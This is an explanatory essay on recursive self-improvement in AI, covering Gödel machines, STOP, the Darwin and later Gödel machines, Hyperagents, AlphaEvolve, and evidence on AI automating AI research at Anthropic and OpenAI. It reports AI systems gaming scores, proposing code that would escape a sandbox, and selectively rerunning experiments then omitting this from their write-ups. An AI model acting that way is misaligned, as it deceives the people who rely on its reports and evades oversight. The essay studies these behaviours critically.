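AlphaGo Zero and the reasoning models could change only the parameters of their neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that could change all of its own software, including the procedure that decides which changes to make. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The Gödel machine is a mathematical design rather than a working system, but most later work on self-rewriting programs treats it as the ideal.

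### A machine that has to prove its improvements

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms, statements it takes as given, which describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility function is a formula for what the machine should maximise, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

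The proof searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that running it now would give a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. As soon as the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, but a new utility function must be better by the standard of the old one. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always caused bugs. A Gödel machine with accurate axioms would never make an edit like that, because it couldn't prove that the edit would help.

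Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal", but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the machine doesn't rewrite itself now, it will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The value of waiting includes that possibility, so the machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so now is better than continuing to search. It therefore won't take a small gain that would prevent a bigger one.

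The theorem assumes that the axioms don't contradict one another. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a useful rewrite, or limit how long that could take, so a Gödel machine that never changes is consistent with the theorem. A rewrite also doesn't have to make the machine more intelligent. Schmidhuber points out that if the best strategy is to press the same lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

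A weak prover would gain very little. Schmidhuber's suggested proof searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to the shorter ones. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program takes a million steps to write its proof, the whole search takes roughly 10²⁶ steps, or about three billion years at a billion steps a second. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the first proof.

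AI has since become very good at proofs, as Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows. That solves only part of the problem, because nobody has axioms that describe what makes an AI system better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool may help the agent or just confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained, and the practical way to find out is to try it. Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements.

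### Trusting a successor

Suppose the machine is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs. The obvious argument for switching is that the successor will make only changes it has proved to be good, so its changes will be good. This argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true, which the machine can't prove.

The reason is a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it in terms of trust, where a proof system trusts itself about a statement if it can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true." Löb showed that a system can prove any statement it trusts itself about. A system that trusted all its own proofs would trust itself about the statement 1 = 2, so it could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't trust all its own proofs, or those of a successor with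 the same axioms.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes, they considered a chain of agents, each of which has to prove that building the next one will achieve a given goal. An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, but then the agents become weaker at every step. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two of their constructions in which the chain can go on forever without any agent falling below a set strength. It also suggests that a self-modifying machine might have to leave part of its code unchanged. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason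 about themselves, and proposes two that stay consistent.

The obstacle matters most when a rewrite is valuable because of what the successor will later prove, and less when the rewrite is something like a faster subroutine with exactly the same outputs. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either. Even so, they can improve AI by testing their changes, and the self-rewriting programs that people have built also test theirs.

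### STOP: an improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can try to improve its own code.

The team scored each improver by running it on a test task and averaging the scores of the programs it produced. In each round, the current improver prompted the language model for better improvers, and the highest-scoring one took over in the next round. So an improvement could help produce the next one, as in a seed AI. However, the process changed only the scaffold, not the language model.

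The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten binary digits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings, and guessing would get half of them right.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the original improver scored 61%. The average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though individual runs sometimes got worse. The team then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, and compared it with the original on five tasks it had not been developed for:

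| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Logic problems (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the new program was a better improver, because both versions had the same starting programs to improve. It's weaker evidence that the process could have continued, since all five tasks were about improving other programs. GPT-4's ideas were mostly standard search methods, such as keeping several good candidates and building on each. People had invented these methods long before, and GPT-4 very likely learned them from its training text. Using them in a scaffold was sometimes new, but Zelikman and colleagues did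 not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts write by hand.

### What happened with weaker models

The team repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral. On average, both made the improver worse. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, but only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. It often proposed a reasonable idea but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Some of its changes replaced pieces of text at random, which did little harm to a short puzzle program but broke the longer improver. Other improvers returned the program they were given, so progress stopped. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly, partly because its changes were mostly small and harmless.

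This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a weak AI would be of little use in improving itself. GPT-3.5 could do the puzzle about as well as GPT-4 but was much worse at rewriting the improver, which shows that self-improvement can need more ability than the task itself.

But this is one small experiment with three models and one main task, and the models differed in more than general ability. The result also depended on how the team ran the loop. Three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) made a worthwhile gain. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, so someone with a reliable test and enough money could keep the successful run and continue from there. Zelikman and colleagues thought that a better scaffold and a larger budget might make up for a weaker model. The experiment therefore supports a minimum level of model ability for this set-up, somewhere between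 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than a fixed level of intelligence below which self-improvement can't work.

STOP, like EURISKO, had trouble with scoring. One program received an accuracy score of over 1,000% because it returned its predictions in a format that the scoring code handled wrongly. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's included code that would run outside the team's sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. An explicit warning didn't lower either rate.

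### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its earlier versions and can return to any of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started it with a simple coding agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent's main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent was also written in Python, so the team assumed that getting better at fixing software would make it better at modifying itself.

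Each round begins by choosing a parent from the archive at random, with the odds in proportion to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to choose it. This gives good agents an advantage but also sends the search to ones it has barely tried.

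Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent then tries 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. The most promising agents try 200 in total. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

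After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. It could view selected lines of a file and replace exact pieces of text, whereas the first agent had to handle whole files. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best one. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have missed this route. Its score roughly matched that of the best open-source agent people had designed for the same language model, which solved 51% of the same 200 tasks, though commercial agents did better.

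The team also ran the system with parts removed. Polyglot is a second benchmark, with short programming tasks in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth version is the most useful for judging self-improvement. The original agent made every change, so the improver never got better, yet the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore required a competent language model, a good test and an archive, but not recursion. The other 11 points suggest that better agents also made better changes, as does the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% in this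 version.

Even those 11 points are uncertain. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much. The team repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with similar results each time, but did not report repeats on SWE-bench.

### A fixed language model

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run. The team says the machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they didn't try this because of the cost. They expect the underlying model to limit how far the agent can get. They stopped after 80 rounds, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had reached that limit.

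People can raise the limit by supplying a better model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished SWE-bench agent's score rose to 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with the same model, so the new scaffold was useful for more than one model. On Polyglot, the gains mostly disappeared when the model changed. With o3-mini, the OpenAI model used to test agents during that run, the finished agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark and the starting agent scored 14.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they scored 33.3% and 32.0%. Much of the improvement may have come from working around o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

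SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and that many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. These flaws don't easily explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same language model, but they make the 50% a poor measure of the final agent's ability.

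### Choosing better ancestors and better evidence

By early 2026 the field was large enough for ICLR, a leading AI conference, to host a workshop on recursive self-improvement. The organisers expected more than 500 people, according to the magazine Foom, but their main contact still described the work as "at an early stage".

Several systems had followed the same basic plan by then. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always let its best version make the next change. Its score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent framework saturated, and calls this its critical negative result. The agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges each agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants.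 Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 100, while agent B solves 25 of 50 and its descendants solve 65 of 100. A has the higher score of the two, but B and its descendants have solved 60% of their tasks, compared with 47% for A and its descendants, so the search favours B.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the evidence behind each change. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failure at a time, which could be bad luck. The Mendel machine also compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks, to find recurring faults, and different agents' attempts at the same task, to see what the successful one did. The Huxley and Mendel machines were tested with the same starting agent, a Qwen language model with 35 billion parameters, and 200 test attempts. On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley machine went from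 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel machine to 78.3%. On Polyglot tasks, they went from 50.8% to 77.9% and 93.2% respectively.

The Mendel and Huxley agents differ by only three tasks on SWE-bench, and the team could afford few repeat runs. The Polyglot result is more convincing because the Mendel agent also improved on harder problems from another benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent fell to 13.3%. A score of 93.2% leaves little room for more progress on Polyglot, so the benchmark would soon stop being a useful test. Liu and colleagues add that better evidence helps only if the language model can work out why an attempt failed. They warn that a model stronger at coding but weaker at general reasoning may improve itself less.

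The starting scores may be more important than the gains. With the Qwen model, the agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench sample before any self-improvement, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine solved after 80 rounds. The samples and starting scaffolds differed, and the newer model may have seen more of the problems in training. Even so, about a year of human work on language models seems to have achieved more than two weeks of an agent rewriting its scaffold.

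### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures. These instructions were specific to programming, and the machine couldn't change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit both. They tried it on programming, predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

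In programming, it did about as well as the original machine. On new papers, its accuracy rose from zero to 71%, and its score for robot rewards rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The first agent scored zero on papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the right one. When the team prevented the system from changing its improvement procedure, the paper score stayed at zero and the robot score reached 0.213, so being able to edit the procedure helped.

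The team then tested whether the improvement procedure had got better. They took improvers that had developed on papers and robots, held them fixed, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent for a new task, which was to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver had a median score of zero, while the developed ones reached 0.630. Transferring only the improver gave nearly the same gain, and transferring only the part that did the earlier tasks gave a much smaller one.

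This comparison is needed to show that a system has become a better improver, and its result is the clearest positive one among these programs. The developed improvers had added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked, both useful for almost any task. But the mathematics agent initially scored zero because of its answer format, so the test partly measured whether an improver could fix that problem.

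The advantage also shrank with time. After the improvers had kept changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier self-improvement gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level at which progress slowed. The language models, tasks, scoring and main method of choosing parents stayed fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

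Other recent systems also keep important parts fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², which accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for the program to exploit its own scoring the way EURISKO's heuristics did. Dream-RSI improves its strategy for exploring ideas by replaying past discoveries, but does not change the underlying coding agent.

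### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has had a small effect on the language model, the part that the other systems couldn't change, though AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies the task, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes, and the best correct programs go into a database that supplies examples for later proposals.

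AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models, whose training requires a great deal of matrix multiplication. In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of the matrix multiplication code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, had therefore helped to speed up the training of its own successors. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each feedback cycle took months.

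A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would do little for Gemini's intelligence. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the part of a model's loss that training can remove takes about a hundred times as much computation. If Google used the whole saving for more training, that part would fall by only about 0.15%. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise holds that cheaper training doesn't establish new abilities. AlphaEvolve could find many more such savings, but people would still have to choose each piece of code and write a test for it.

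## AI doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

The self-rewriting agents could improve their scaffolds, but they couldn't train a better language model. The companies that make language models can, and each new model helps their staff build the next one. This makes these companies the closest thing so far to a self-improving system, though people are still a large part of it.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

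Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Before this rise, from 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each engineer produced stayed constant, although Anthropic released three generations of Claude. These weak early models wrote snippets that people pasted into their own programs. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer.

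Anthropic also tests Claude on research. It gives every new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

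In another project, Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

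Anthropic then looked at smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models only the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. A random sample of moments would have been a fairer test than either set.

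Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. The company's researchers decide which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that people ask for more code when it takes less work to produce. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, though they did nothing to make the next model more intelligent. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on them, so Claude didn't save it four years of work.

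An important research result may need only a few lines of code. Most of the work is deciding what to try and testing whether it helped, and the tests can take weeks on expensive chips. Anthropic also found that as Claude wrote more code, people couldn't review it fast enough.

Staff surveys have their own problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its February 2026 risk report had used an earlier survey. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the earlier survey's results were little help in judging the risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

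METR knew this from its own randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

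These developers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The more lasting lesson is that skilled people who had just done the work couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers now took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The method had become less reliable by then, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the real speed-up was larger than its estimates.

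### OpenAI and Google

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI as useful as a research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first. It used "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up.

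*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure (3.1 before rounding) measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Like the amount of code, it can go up because people delegate work they would otherwise have skipped.

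OpenAI also said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks.

Google's comparable figures are older. In April 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers had accepted AI suggestions in well over 30% of new code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had also made Gemini's training about 1% faster. Neither figure measures how much AI sped up Google's research as a whole.

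### Has progress itself sped up?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. Anthropic compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate, using a version of Epoch AI's capability index that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the resulting estimates. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September 2026, the recent rate was estimated to be at least 1.5 times the earlier rate. The estimate was about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller model, Haiku, and rose to about 1.9 times with newer internal models included.

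After investigating with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup.

If the estimate that progress doubled is correct, AI multiplied the rate of progress by somewhere between 1.3 and 2, far less than either the eightfold increase in code or the fourfold increase in the staff poll. The lower figure assumes that AI caused just over half of the increase. In that case, the rate would have risen from 1 to almost 1.5 without AI, and AI made progress about a third faster by bringing it to 2. The upper figure assumes that AI caused the whole increase.

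Outsiders can't check how much of the increase came from AI and how much from more chips or staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The speed-up may also be narrower than an overall index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on the other things an adult can do may not have sped up as much.

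### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates an AI by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take about an hour and a half. METR then began to run out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less.

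Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on new, longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time at tasks of that length, and the figure doesn't cover work that can't be scored automatically. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

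Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on some of that work. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is especially relevant to self-improvement, because a system that can't design a good evaluation still needs people to define what counts as better.

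Models are also poor at judging research plans. Anthropic tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

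*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a good problem, and tactical taste, which is designing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste in *TasteVal*.

They wrote eight new research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could train on the answers. In a similar task that they published as an example, the researcher gets 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million tokens, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine languages as well as possible.

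The model under test described each experiment instead of writing code for it. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiment and reported back, so differences in score came mostly from the choice of experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research, within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same limits, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

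The main score is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result scores 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03, meaning an expert could match it with about 3% of the computing time. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 0.07. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123.

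The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every 3 months since. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So most of the recent speed-up came from models reaching good results sooner rather than reaching better ones.

Unlike in most research, the model also saw a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and its data on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts did not attempt the harder version, but one would expect such a drop if the models depend on clear feedback.

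The best human researchers were more careful not to mistake luck for improvement than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. Early on, they measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained an invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. TasteVal shows that a model can experiment more efficiently than experts on problems where existing ideas are enough.

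### Epoch AI's test: inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that did require a new idea. Researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to solve the same problem. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

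On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeatedly running almost the same training and reporting the best outcome. If luck typically moves a score by one point either way, the best of 20 identical runs will be nearly two points above average even if nothing has really improved. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own. People would have to check all the work of a researcher like this, which would use up some of the time it saved.

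Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after some disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and the older Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work as well as coming up with one.

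The models fell short of a good published result in this test, but that doesn't show that they fell short of an ordinary researcher. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget would not have invented it either. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

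### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and access to the open web to answer each question. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

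The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but they clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents gave up on their best ideas too easily. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, most of them after small tests on artificial data, and concluded that no such method could work. It then spent over 100 hours improving a paper about this negative result.

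The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave these recommendations too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding qualifications instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it made most of the same mistakes, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

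Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement isn't close. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, so the rejections probably weren't due only to prejudice.

### Why good experimenters make poor inventors

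Newer models probably don't fully explain the difference. TasteVal's best result came from Opus 5.5, but Opus 4.8, which wrote both of the rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far behind the best experts.

A better explanation is how much people had decided beforehand. In TasteVal, people had chosen the problem, the data and the score, so a model could make progress by trying something sensible, reading the result and adjusting. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at deciding what would count as an answer, how much evidence was enough, and when to throw everything away and start again, all of which they had to do themselves.

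The models in Epoch AI's test did have a clear score, so their result needs a further explanation. They were competing with a method that already used much of what was known, so combining familiar ideas could probably add little. In TasteVal, most of the experts combined familiar ideas. EURISKO, too, seldom found new methods.

Anthropic argues that invention may not matter much. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI that is good at this could speed up most of the work even if it never has an original idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research.

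SDPO complicates Anthropic's argument, though. It improves one stage of training, which is much closer to ordinary progress than to an invention like the transformer, and the models had trouble with it even with information about how it worked.

### Where the laboratories stand

In the third of Yudkowsky's four stages, the AI does much of the programming while progress still depends on people's creativity. Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly at this stage. METR's estimate of doubled progress is consistent with it, because people who can test each idea in half the time may get twice as far with the same supply of ideas.

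AI has already reached the last stage, where it makes the same kinds of improvement as its developers, on some tasks with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score, such as making training code faster. Supervising a stronger model might count as another, but people still had to choose that problem and decide how to measure success.

If Anthropic's staff all left, Claude could probably go on making this kind of improvement for a while, but it probably couldn't run the rest of the research. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. If the test is whether improvement would soon stop without people, the laboratories are still on the direct route, although a growing part of the work no longer needs people.

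### When might a model build its successor?

The most aggressive forecasts put the automation of AI research in 2027. In November 2026 Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own research and concluded that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that it could take longer if there are bottlenecks or the estimates are wrong.

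METR's time horizons lead to similar dates. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, by around September 2027. A model with that horizon could do large research projects only if they had checkable answers, and it would still fail at half of them.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its deadline without any model building its successor alone. In June 2026, Anthropic gave no date for that but said it could happen "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic considered a stall unlikely because every ability it could measure was still improving along the same curve.

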